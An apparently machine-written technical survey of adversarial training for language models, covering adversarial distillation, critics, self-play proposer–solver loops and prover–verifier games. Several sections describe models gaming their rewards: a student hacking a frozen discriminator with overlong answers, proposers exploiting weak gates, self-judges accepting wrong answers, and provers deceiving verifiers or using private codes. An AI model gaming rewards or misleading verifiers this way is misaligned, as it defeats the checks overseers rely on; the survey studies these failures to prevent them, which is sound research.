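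Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used this approach in 2016 in generative adversarial imitation learning. They trained a policy, such as the controller of a simulated robot, to act like an expert. A discriminator compares the policy's actions with the expert's, and the policy earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. If the policy simply copies the expert's recorded actions, one mistake can put it in a situation the expert never met and the record doesn't cover. The adversarial reward also applies in situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

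Language models that learn by copying a teacher's text face the same difficulty. If the teacher is a commercial model that returns text without its probabilities, the student has no direct way to find out how good its own answers are. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a Microsoft paper, supplied the missing feedback with Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a score s. For every prompt it compares the two models' answers:

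- discriminator loss: −log σ(s(teacher's answer) − s(student's answer))
- student's reward: s(student's answer)

The first line is the pairing loss from image GANs. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter student, it did one point better than the ordinary classification loss. The student learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes eight answers to each prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely.

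With this rescaling, scores of −9, −10 and −11 for three of the student's answers give it exactly the same signal as scores of 3, 2 and 1. It therefore doesn't matter if the discriminator scores the teacher's answer far above all three, as long as it ranks the student's answers sensibly. If the discriminator recognises the teacher by some feature that none of the student's answers has, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise, and the rescaling magnifies them.

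### Warm-up, results and a frozen discriminator

Chi and colleagues start with a warm-up, one pass through the data in which the student copies the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Two adversarial passes follow. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, with about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o graded the results against its own answers, so a score of 50 means parity with GPT-4o. These are the scores for a student with 7 billion parameters:

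| Training | Chat test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

When the student skipped its warm-up, its answers were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator told them apart too easily. An untrained discriminator gave scores that were too uninformative to improve the student. Doubling the discriminator's size lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score by one point and the 7-billion-parameter student's by 0.3, although Hyun and colleagues had found a larger discriminator useful for images.

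GAD beat copying on all four test sets for every student in this comparison. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on the chat test, just above the teacher's 51.7. But its answers on that test averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same model before training, and graders may favour longer answers. Chi and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, which biases the reported scores upward. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD more than half the time, so the improvement is probably real, though the scores may overstate it.

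The best evidence for training the discriminator continuously comes from a comparison with a fixed reward model. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a warmed-up student's answers for two passes, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. GAD showed no comparable failure. A discriminator that keeps learning can respond when the student finds a trick, although the longer answers suggest that it doesn't remove every bias.

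### Why the discriminator should remember old answers

A discriminator that keeps learning gives a reward that keeps changing. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score for an answer is

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

plus a constant for each prompt. This is the text version of the ratio p/q that an ideal GAN discriminator estimates, and its denominator moves at every update.

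Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. A's score exceeds B's by log 16, or 2.77. If the student then overshoots and gives A 95% of the time, the gap becomes −1.56 and the reward favours B. The reward pushes the student in the right direction both times, but real discriminators learn from small samples, so they also react to chance changes in the latest batch. They can also forget earlier faults. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator may no longer penalise them when they return. A GAN has the same weakness when its generator keeps switching from one kind of image to another.

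Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of recent comparisons, each with its prompt and the teacher's answer, and draw half of every discriminator batch from the pool. The student still learns only from its current answers. In the example, a pool with equal numbers of A and B changes the two gaps to 2.01 and 0.42. The reward swings less, but the second gap now has the wrong sign, because A still gets the higher reward even though the student already gives it too often.

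Old answers make the reward steadier but also out of date. The proof that they reduce the reward's error assumes that the gain in steadiness outweighs the error from being out of date. This pool limits that error by keeping only answers from about the last 16 steps.

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's average score, depending on the student and the grader. All 24 comparisons favoured it, though they aren't independent because they share prompts and models. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once with the pool, compared with six times without it. Its average accuracy was about 90% either way, so a student can keep improving even when the discriminator is usually right.

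The same experiments also tested GAD independently, and the results were less favorable than the original ones. Across two students and three graders, GAD's average lead over plain copying ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. For the Qwen student, one grader scored the two methods almost equally.

### Discriminators with a narrower job

In some designs, the discriminator's score is only part of the reward. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a language model learns tasks whose answers a program can check, and a discriminator compares its responses with human ones. The discriminator's score counts only if the response passes the check, so the model can't earn reward by sounding human while being wrong. The discriminator also trains only on responses that pass, since otherwise it could tell the model's responses from human ones by spotting errors the checker already catches.

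*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses discriminators to limit how far a model moves from a frozen reference copy during training on human preferences. The usual limit compares token probabilities, which treats "Hi there" and "Hit there" as close and "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" as far apart. The discriminators instead compare the two models' internal activations. Activations are continuous, so gradients can flow through them and the adversarial part needs no reinforcement learning. Adding this limit to several existing methods improved their results on a standard chat benchmark.

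### A critic whose objections someone checks

A discriminator rewards resemblance, which is a poor substitute for correctness when the teacher makes mistakes or there is no teacher. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a critic that must name a specific fault. For example, when a generator writes a biography, the critic picks one claim that is probably false, and an outside validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

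This follows from a simple piece of mathematics. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if output a for instruction s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so its correctness equals the lowest R over all of them. Finding that minimum by exhaustive checking is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program with endless possible inputs. The critic searches for it instead:

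max over generator, min over critic of E[R(s, a, c)]

The two problems are equivalent only if the critic always finds a fault when there is one. A real critic misses some faults, and the generator then gets full reward for a faulty output.

In eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. For code, the critic proposes test cases and the validator runs them. The average benchmark score rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 and used eleven times as many problems.

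Wu and colleagues then removed each safeguard in turn, using a 4-billion-parameter model on the same biographies:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The generator trained against the frozen critic scored higher on the headline measure, but the counts show that it did so partly by saying less. The generator trained against a critic that kept training produced more correct facts than before. Another warning sign was that the generator soon won most rounds against the frozen critic, as the share of challenged claims that proved correct quickly rose to about 81%. Against the other critic, that share rose slowly, to about 60% by round 16. In the coding experiments, a frozen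 critic's test cases became small variations on earlier ones, and the rate at which they exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%.

The validator matters just as much, as the row with random verdicts shows. It stops the critic from winning with a plausible but false objection, which is a serious risk when a judge can't check the facts.

### When the student can't imitate the teacher

In all the imitation schemes above, the teacher's behaviour is fixed. If the student can't reproduce some feature of it, the discriminator can always use that feature to tell them apart, however well the student does the task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed letting the teacher's behaviour change too, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explaining AI alignment and mathematics.

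The game has three players. Hugh is a human demonstrator, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a discriminator that guesses which of them produced an output. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass as Arthur. If the task is to explain an idea and Arthur can write only short, plain sentences, Hugh should give a good explanation in short, plain sentences. Eva then has to look for differences in the quality of the explanation, which is what the designer wanted Arthur to improve.

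Christiano proposes this game for safety reasons. A system trained to maximize a person's approval may learn to manipulate that person, and it may be able to do so long before it can imitate a human well. Imitation avoids this incentive but fails when the system lacks some human ability. In the game, Arthur's reward depends only on being indistinguishable from someone doing the task acceptably, not on its effects on the world. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, taking one would let her distinguish Arthur from such a person.

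The method can teach only what Christiano calls the intersection of the two players' abilities. Arthur can learn the task unless Eva can divide all the methods of doing it into two groups, one that Hugh can't learn and one that Arthur can't. The intersection may be much weaker than either player's own abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Christiano proposed extending it through repeated rounds of training, with AI systems assisting the human, but was unsure how often that would work.

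Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. Eva might need to explain its guesses or give detailed enough feedback for Hugh to learn by trial and error. A human also can't take part in the millions of rounds that a discriminator needs. Christiano suggests consulting the human on only a small share of decisions once the system is in use. Arthur can't predict which ones, so it has to act as if any decision might be checked. The essay offers no experiment, and its method requires, as GANs do, that Eva and Arthur stay roughly equal in strength.

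## Training a model on problems it sets itself

In proposer–solver self-play, a language model writes the tasks it trains on, whereas the schemes in the last section trained models on outside material, such as a teacher's answers or a list of instructions. The proposer writes tasks, the solver attempts them, and both usually start from the same model. Both roles can earn high rewards from tasks that teach nothing, so the results depend heavily on the data gate, the filter that selects which tasks enter training.

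### The training loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles and used a Python interpreter to check its work. Each task concerns a program, an input and the resulting output. The loop runs as follows:

1. Propose: the model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a program with an input.
2. Check: Python runs the program twice. The task fails if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
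3. Admit: valid tasks enter a growing pool, with Python's output as the correct answer.
4. Solve: the model sees the task with one part missing, which may be the output, the input or the program.
5. Reward both roles: the solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.
6. Update: one reinforcement learning step uses the rewards from both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task.

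When the program is missing, the solver sees a short description and half of the program's input–output pairs. The program it writes must also work on the hidden half, which discourages programs that just list the known cases.

To save computation, Zhao and colleagues run a program only twice to check that it always gives the same output. This is a weak test. A program that prints heads or tails at random would pass it half the time, but only one time in 512 with ten runs.

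Zhao and colleagues started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on math benchmarks, although the model had practised only on programs. The combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The gate checks programs and answers but not reasoning, and a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced reasoning that they found worrying.

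*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to math problems in ordinary language, where no code interpreter can supply the answer. It trains two separate copies of a model in turn. A frozen solver answers each new question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026, *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*). R-Zero keeps only the questions on which 30% to 70% of the answers match the most common one. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.49 points on math benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

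### Why harder tasks earn the proposer more

A proposer rewarded for the solver's successes would write trivial tasks, and one rewarded for the solver's failures would write impossible ones. The solver learns nothing from either kind. With methods such as GRPO, a task that the solver always or never solves produces no gradient, because every attempt's reward equals the group's average.

Absolute Zero therefore gives the proposer a reward of 1 − r, where r is the solver's success rate, but gives nothing when r is 0 or 1. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver only just manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. R-Zero's reward peaks when half the solver's answers agree. Under both rewards, as *Dr. Zero* (2026) points out, easy questions earn less as the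 solver improves, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

The exact success rate at which the reward peaks may matter little. When Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, its final validation accuracy fell by only 2%.

### What the rules of a board game provide

Self-play worked in Go because the rules define every legal move and settle who won. A player can't keep beating an improving opponent without getting better at the game. Dineen and colleagues argue that a question in ordinary language offers no such guarantee. The solver can fail because the question is ambiguous, lacks information or comes with a wrong answer.

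In place of rules, a gate decides which questions to admit, and the proposer can learn to exploit its errors. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer starts from a known answer, runs searches and writes a question that should lead to it. The gate admits the question only if the solver can answer it from the documents that the proposer found. If those are five biographies, the proposer can ask who was born earliest. This question can pass the gate because the five biographies answer it, but the solver has almost no chance of answering it with all of Wikipedia to search.

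Lu and colleagues made this trick harder by mixing four unrelated documents into the check. With this check, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5. Without any such check, their results average about 42.2, so nearly all the benefit of self-play disappeared.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems improve themselves most where verification is strongest, as with formal proof checkers, and least where a model relies on its own assessment.

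### Seven runs with and without the gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gate matters more than the reward in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model in both roles, for up to 700 steps per run. In the first task, the solver predicts the output of a short Python function. The second task has the same form but uses a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives a single integer.

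The gate admits a Python task to the pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, any proposal in a readable format enters. The solver is rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreement, which is the share of the 16 answers in its group that match its own. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight new attempts. Success means matching the true output in some runs and the proposer's claimed output in others.

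| Gate | Standard for the proposer's reward | Standard for the solver's reward | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
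| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| No training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The solver learned Python under every reward when the gate was on, including one computed without the ground truth, but all four Python runs without the gate ended up performing far worse than the untrained model.

Rewarding true answers didn't help there because many of the tasks had no predictable answer. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random internal ordering, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. These programs filled the task pool, and the solver's reward became uninformative.

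The small language can't express such programs, so its interpreter does part of the gate's job. Solvers that earned reward for true outputs stayed near the untrained score even with the gate off, while those that earned it for agreement still collapsed. (The test had only 150 problems, so chance alone could move a score by about 0.04. The two collapses are clear, but the gains with the gate on are less certain.)

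Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability, and that none of the rewards they tested is enough without one. But their proposer formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver always fails, while Absolute Zero gives these tasks no reward. A proposer reward without that flaw might do better with the gate off, though it would still need a way to detect unpredictable programs that the solver occasionally guesses right.

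### When every answer agrees and is wrong

Suppose ten of the 16 answers are the same wrong number, four are right, and the other two match no other answer. Each copy of the wrong answer gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625. Each right answer gets 0.25, and the remaining two get 0.0625 each. The average reward is 0.46, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

Once all 16 answers are identical, each earns a reward of 1.0. Each reward then equals the average, so there is no gradient to correct a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues tracked the difference between the agreement reward and true accuracy. In both Python runs with an agreement reward and no gate, this difference reached about 1.0, the largest possible value, within roughly 200 steps.

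Rewarding agreement works better with the gate on, presumably because correct answers match when a program has one definite output, while wrong answers vary. The same reward then reinforces correct answers.

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner with a truthful proposer, whose reward was based on true outputs, than with one whose reward was based on its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that a truthful proposer favours clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge most easily, whether or not they are right. The rewards then don't correct the errors, because a solver that gives the same wrong answer every time earns 1.0, and the proposer also earns 1.0 when the solver fails every task.

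This finding needs to be replicated. It rests on how quickly two Python runs collapsed, and in the small language the run with the truthful proposer ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

### How much the gate can leak

Real gates are imperfect, so in some runs Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. These runs used Python, the agreement reward and the proposer's claimed outputs.

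The training measurements changed first. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy on the trained task fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but only 0.004 with a 40% leak. A broader average that included other kinds of problem did not show this collapse. It was 0.329 with a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value, and fell below that value only at 70%.

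A validity check that accepts 5% of invalid tasks can leave far more than 5% of the pool invalid. If nine in ten proposals are invalid, the check accepts 4.5 invalid tasks for every 10 valid ones, so almost a third of new tasks are invalid. These tasks then influence what the proposer writes next, so training in a loop may tolerate less error than training on a fixed dataset.

Late in the strictest run, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and learning stalled after about 440 steps. Loosening the gate to let in more tasks did not improve the final accuracy at any leak tested. When Pu and colleagues used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, against 0.686 with the strict gate throughout. It is unclear why this did so much worse than a 5% leak from the start, so results may vary a good deal between runs. Pu and colleagues recommend adding outside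 problems from time to time instead of loosening the gate.

### When the proposer's gradient is out of date

Even when the tasks are valid, the solver keeps changing, so an update to the proposer can be wrong by the time it takes effect, as can happen when two networks' updates cycle. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which a solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability σ(φ − τ), where σ is the logistic function. The proposer aims for a success rate of one half, so its ideal question has τ = φ.

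Suppose the solver's ability φ is 0 and the proposer writes questions of difficulty τ = 0.5. The solver gets 38% of them right, so the gradient pushes the proposer towards easier questions. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 1. The solver now gets 62% of the same questions right, so the proposer should have made them harder.

The reversal happens only when a single update improves the solver by more than the questions were ahead of it. Smaller solver updates therefore make the reversal rarer, but they also slow learning.

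Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero and tested the solver from each iteration on the questions from every iteration. A separate model, DeepSeek-3.2, supplied the correct answers. If the loop worked as intended, later questions would be harder for any given solver. The third proposer wrote harder questions, but the fourth wrote easier ones for every solver, and the fifth wrote harder ones again. On average, solvers got 44.3% of their own proposer's questions right, with no trend towards 50%.

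This zigzag fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because chance differences between training phases could produce the same pattern. R-Zero's reward also depends on whether answers agree, not whether they are correct, so its proposer wasn't trained to reach 50% on this measure.

DARC trains the proposer and the solver one after the other, so the proposer's target doesn't change as the solver learns. The proposer first learns to write questions about a document at a requested difficulty, using a fixed solver to measure how hard they are. Fan and colleagues then freeze the proposer, generate a full set of questions with it, and train the solver on them from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can see the document produces each training answer by voting over its own attempts, and the solver in training has to reach that answer from the question alone.

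DARC raised average scores across nine benchmarks and three base models by 10.9 points, more than R-Zero did. Access to documents probably explains part of that lead, but DARC also beat SPICE, a method in which the two roles adapt to each other, when both used the same documents.

### When the problems stop varying

R-Zero lowers the proposer's reward for near-duplicate questions within a batch, but Dineen and colleagues found that the proposer still settled on a narrow set of templates between the first and second iterations. The solver's average score on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with 8-billion-parameter ones. Both final scores were above the gate's upper limit of 0.7, and most questions had become too easy to use.

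The result from Dineen and colleagues seems to conflict with the 44.3% that Fan and colleagues measured. Both could be right, though, because Dineen and colleagues scored agreement, and a solver can agree with itself on wrong answers.

Two common measures of variety did not detect the change. Word overlap between questions stayed flat, as did the share of questions far in meaning from all earlier ones. But the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of question, showed that variety had stopped growing. The proposer's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, also settled early.

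One remedy is vocabulary dropout. For each batch, the program bans a new random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, apart from those needed for formatting, so the proposer can't rely on one template for long. The ban applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes the solver's questions.

| Solver's average on six math benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
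| No training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero, 15% of tokens banned | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| R-Zero, 25% of tokens banned | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Five iterations of ordinary R-Zero improved the larger model by only half a point, so dropout helped where ordinary training had barely worked. The smaller model couldn't write well with a quarter of its vocabulary missing. Pairing an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver gave a score of 38.8 without dropout, hardly better than two small models, and dropout lowered the score.

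Dropout doesn't make the answers more reliable. In the last iteration at the larger size, an outside model confirmed the answers to 325 of the 1,408 questions in the useful difficulty range (23%) with dropout, compared with 163 of 510 (32%) for ordinary R-Zero. Dropout therefore doubled the number of questions with confirmed answers but lowered their share. A vote among the solver's answers can't distinguish a hard question from a badly posed one.

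*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) directly rewards the proposer for writing questions that vary in meaning. The method sorts about 12,500 existing math problems into 128 groups by similarity and counts how often the proposer's questions fall into each group. The proposer earns a bonus for questions in groups it has rarely used. This bonus multiplies the reward for difficulty, so an unusual but unsolvable question earns nothing. The counts carry over between iterations, unlike R-Zero's penalty for duplicates. The method scored highest on six of seven benchmarks, but it needs the existing problems to define the groups.

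### Freezing one of the roles

If the two roles can lead each other astray, it might be safer to train only one. Lu and colleagues tried this with their search model:

| Roles in training | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 41.5 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Both | 49.5 |

With a fixed proposer, the solver's success rate quickly climbed to about 0.9. Its accuracy on two held-out test sets rose and then fell, which suggests it was overfitting to one kind of question. When the proposer was trained too, the solver's success rate rose and later dipped as the questions became harder.

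DARC also freezes its proposer but works well, probably because it first trains the proposer to write questions at any requested difficulty. The fixed proposer here had no such training, and the solver soon outgrew it. The solver needs a supply of harder tasks, but they don't have to come from an opponent that adapts in real time.

Freezing the proposer preserves some variety. Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, but stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter model when the proposer was frozen. They suggest that updates from two roles put twice the pressure on the shared weights. The proposer's entropy was higher than the solver's throughout, so most of the narrowing happened in the solver.

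The self-play models did better than the untrained models when given few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the untrained models caught up and slightly overtook them, though their lead was not statistically significant. On these benchmarks, self-play seems mostly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

### When the model marks its own answers

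Some schemes ask the model to judge whether a given answer is correct without a reference answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems written by people. The experiment had no proposer, so it isolates the effect of self-judging.

A 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each question, judged them, and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In a control run that rewarded answers matching the correct one, the share accepted stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 0.03.

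Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without extended reasoning. This left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy, since the gap can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. On a related test with full reasoning, accuracy was 0.836 and the gap was only 0.086. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which are the ones a proposer tries to write.

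Adding more judges didn't stop wrong answers from being accepted. Zhou required three models from different families to accept an answer, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou used their joint verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. In that test, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

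The method prevented false progress, but accuracy still stayed roughly flat. It also needs a judge that can solve the problems. The judge here could reason at length and got 93% of them right. On coding problems, committing to its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

### Checks to run during training

The solver's reward can look excellent during several of these failures, so a designer needs measurements that don't feed back into training.

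| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Grade a sample of the solver's answers against true answers that never enter training | The reward rises and accuracy doesn't |
| Score the trained task separately from other benchmarks | It falls while the overall average holds |
| Run a sample of admitted programs ten times, or have an independent solver work through admitted questions | Outputs change between runs, or the independent answers often disagree with the stored ones |
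| Plot the solver's success rate for each task | Most tasks sit at 0% or 100% |
| Count how many proposals the gate admits, and why it rejects the rest | New tasks dry up and the solver keeps repeating old ones |
| Give one saved solver the questions from every iteration | Later questions are no harder for it |
| Group questions by meaning from the first iteration onwards | The number of groups stops growing |

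A hundred graded answers are enough to start the first check, because they keep the standard error on accuracy to at most 0.05. That is small enough to detect a jump in the gap from 0.16 to 0.44 while the gate can still be repaired.

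## Training a prover and a verifier

In Zhou's experiments, a judge stopped accepting wrong answers when it solved each problem itself before judging. This doesn't help with problems the judge can't solve, which prover–verifier games are meant to handle. In these games, a weak but trusted verifier learns to use messages from a strong, untrusted prover.

This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers), and the verifier can multiply but can't search for factors. If the prover sends 83 and 97, the verifier only has to multiply them to confirm the answer.

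In the theory of interactive proofs, a good verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the right answer is "no". A verifier that multiplies the factors it receives and accepts only an exact match has both properties. Neither is enough alone, because a verifier could be complete by accepting every message or sound by rejecting every message.

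### Who commits first

Let v(a | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives to answer a after it sees the problem x and the message z. Anil and colleagues use these losses, averaged over problems:

- verifier: −log v(right answer | x, z)
- prover: −log v("yes" | x, z)

The prover therefore helps the verifier when the number is composite and works against it when the number is prime, and the verifier isn't told which case it is in.

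Whether these losses produce a verifier that checks anything depends on the order of play. The players may fix their weights one after the other or at the same time, and the problem to be solved, called the instance, may appear before, between or after those choices. That makes eight games:

| Order of play | Is a complete and sound pair always an equilibrium? | Is an equilibrium always complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
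|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood the zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, then the players in any order (three games) | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the instance. If the instance is 8,051, which is composite, the strategy "always say yes" has zero loss, even though it involves no multiplication to check the factors and would give the wrong answer for any prime.

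Suppose half the numbers are composite and the prover commits to its strategy first. If it sends factors for every composite number, the verifier can infer that any number sent without factors is prime. The verifier then answers "no" to the primes with certainty, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover sends nothing for any number, the verifier's best option is to give "yes" a probability of ½, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending nothing useful, a strategy comparable to "flooding the zone", which means drowning the truth in disinformation.

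This happens because the prover's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Half the numbers are composite, so a verifier that makes the best use of the prover's messages gives "yes" an average probability of ½, whatever the prover sends. The logarithm falls more when a probability drops below ½ than it rises when another goes above ½ by the same amount, so the prover's average reward is highest when the verifier gives every number a probability of ½. If the reward were the probability itself, the average reward would be the same whatever the prover sent.

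When both players commit to their strategies simultaneously, there is an equilibrium with useful proofs, but the state described earlier, in which the verifier ignores the prover, is also an equilibrium. In the example, the prover is always silent and the verifier always answers ½.

Gradient training can escape this trap if the prover starts out sending some valid proofs. Suppose it sends factors for half the composite numbers. Out of 100 numbers, it is silent about 25 composites and 50 primes, so the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 after silence and 1 after valid factors. The prover can lower its loss by proving more composites. As it does, the probability of "yes" after silence falls, which gives the prover more reason to send proofs, until it proves every composite and silence means "prime". Anil and colleagues prove convergence of this kind in a similar toy game, assuming the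 verifier learns much faster than the prover. A prover that commits first moves toward proving fewer composites, because it takes into account that every extra proof lowers the probability of "yes" after silence.

All three problems disappear if the verifier commits to a strategy before the instance is chosen. If the verifier accepts any two numbers, the prover will send meaningless ones when the instance is prime. A verifier that ignores messages will be wrong about many numbers. Only a complete and sound verifier has zero loss against the prover's best reply, so such a verifier is the Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that one exists among the strategies the verifier can represent.

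### The FindThePlus test

Anil and colleagues tried the game on 10 × 10 images of red and blue pixels, each containing one plus sign. The prover sees the whole image and always argues that the plus is blue. Its message is a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four small windows. The verifier judges the image only from the pixels in these windows, so the prover can influence where the verifier looks but can't change the pixels there.

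The prover and verifier took alternating gradient steps, which target a Nash equilibrium, because the gradients for a true Stackelberg game take a lot of computation. To stop the verifier from ignoring the messages early on, the prover was first trained to classify the images with about 80% accuracy. Training it until it stopped improving made the game go worse. The toy game had needed five verifier updates per prover update to be stable, but here one was enough. When the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75%, the prover got more steps per round, up to 15. That suits a game in which the verifier leads, since the prover, as the follower, needs time to find its best reply.

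High accuracy during training proves little, because the verifier may have learned to rely on a quirk of this particular prover that reveals the answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they directly optimized the message for each image to maximize the probability of a "yes". The verifier still accepted every blue plus. It rejected every red one in the first attack and 99% of them in the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, whose reward depended on the verifier being right, accepted everything.

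(Their table gives the cooperative verifier a precision of 0. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, so it can't be 0 for a verifier that accepts every blue plus. The captions call the same figure specificity, the share of "no" images that the verifier rejects, which fits.)

These are the best results from four random seeds, at the checkpoint that resisted attack best, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment shows that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not that it does so reliably. The attack on a frozen verifier is the part most worth copying, because it revealed a total failure that was not visible in the training accuracy.

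### Private codes

The cooperative verifier failed because training gave its prover no incentive to send evidence. A prover that can solve the problem can just send the answer, for instance by making the first number in its message large when the answer is "yes". The verifier learns to read this code and is always right. Any other prover can then get a "yes" by sending a large first number.

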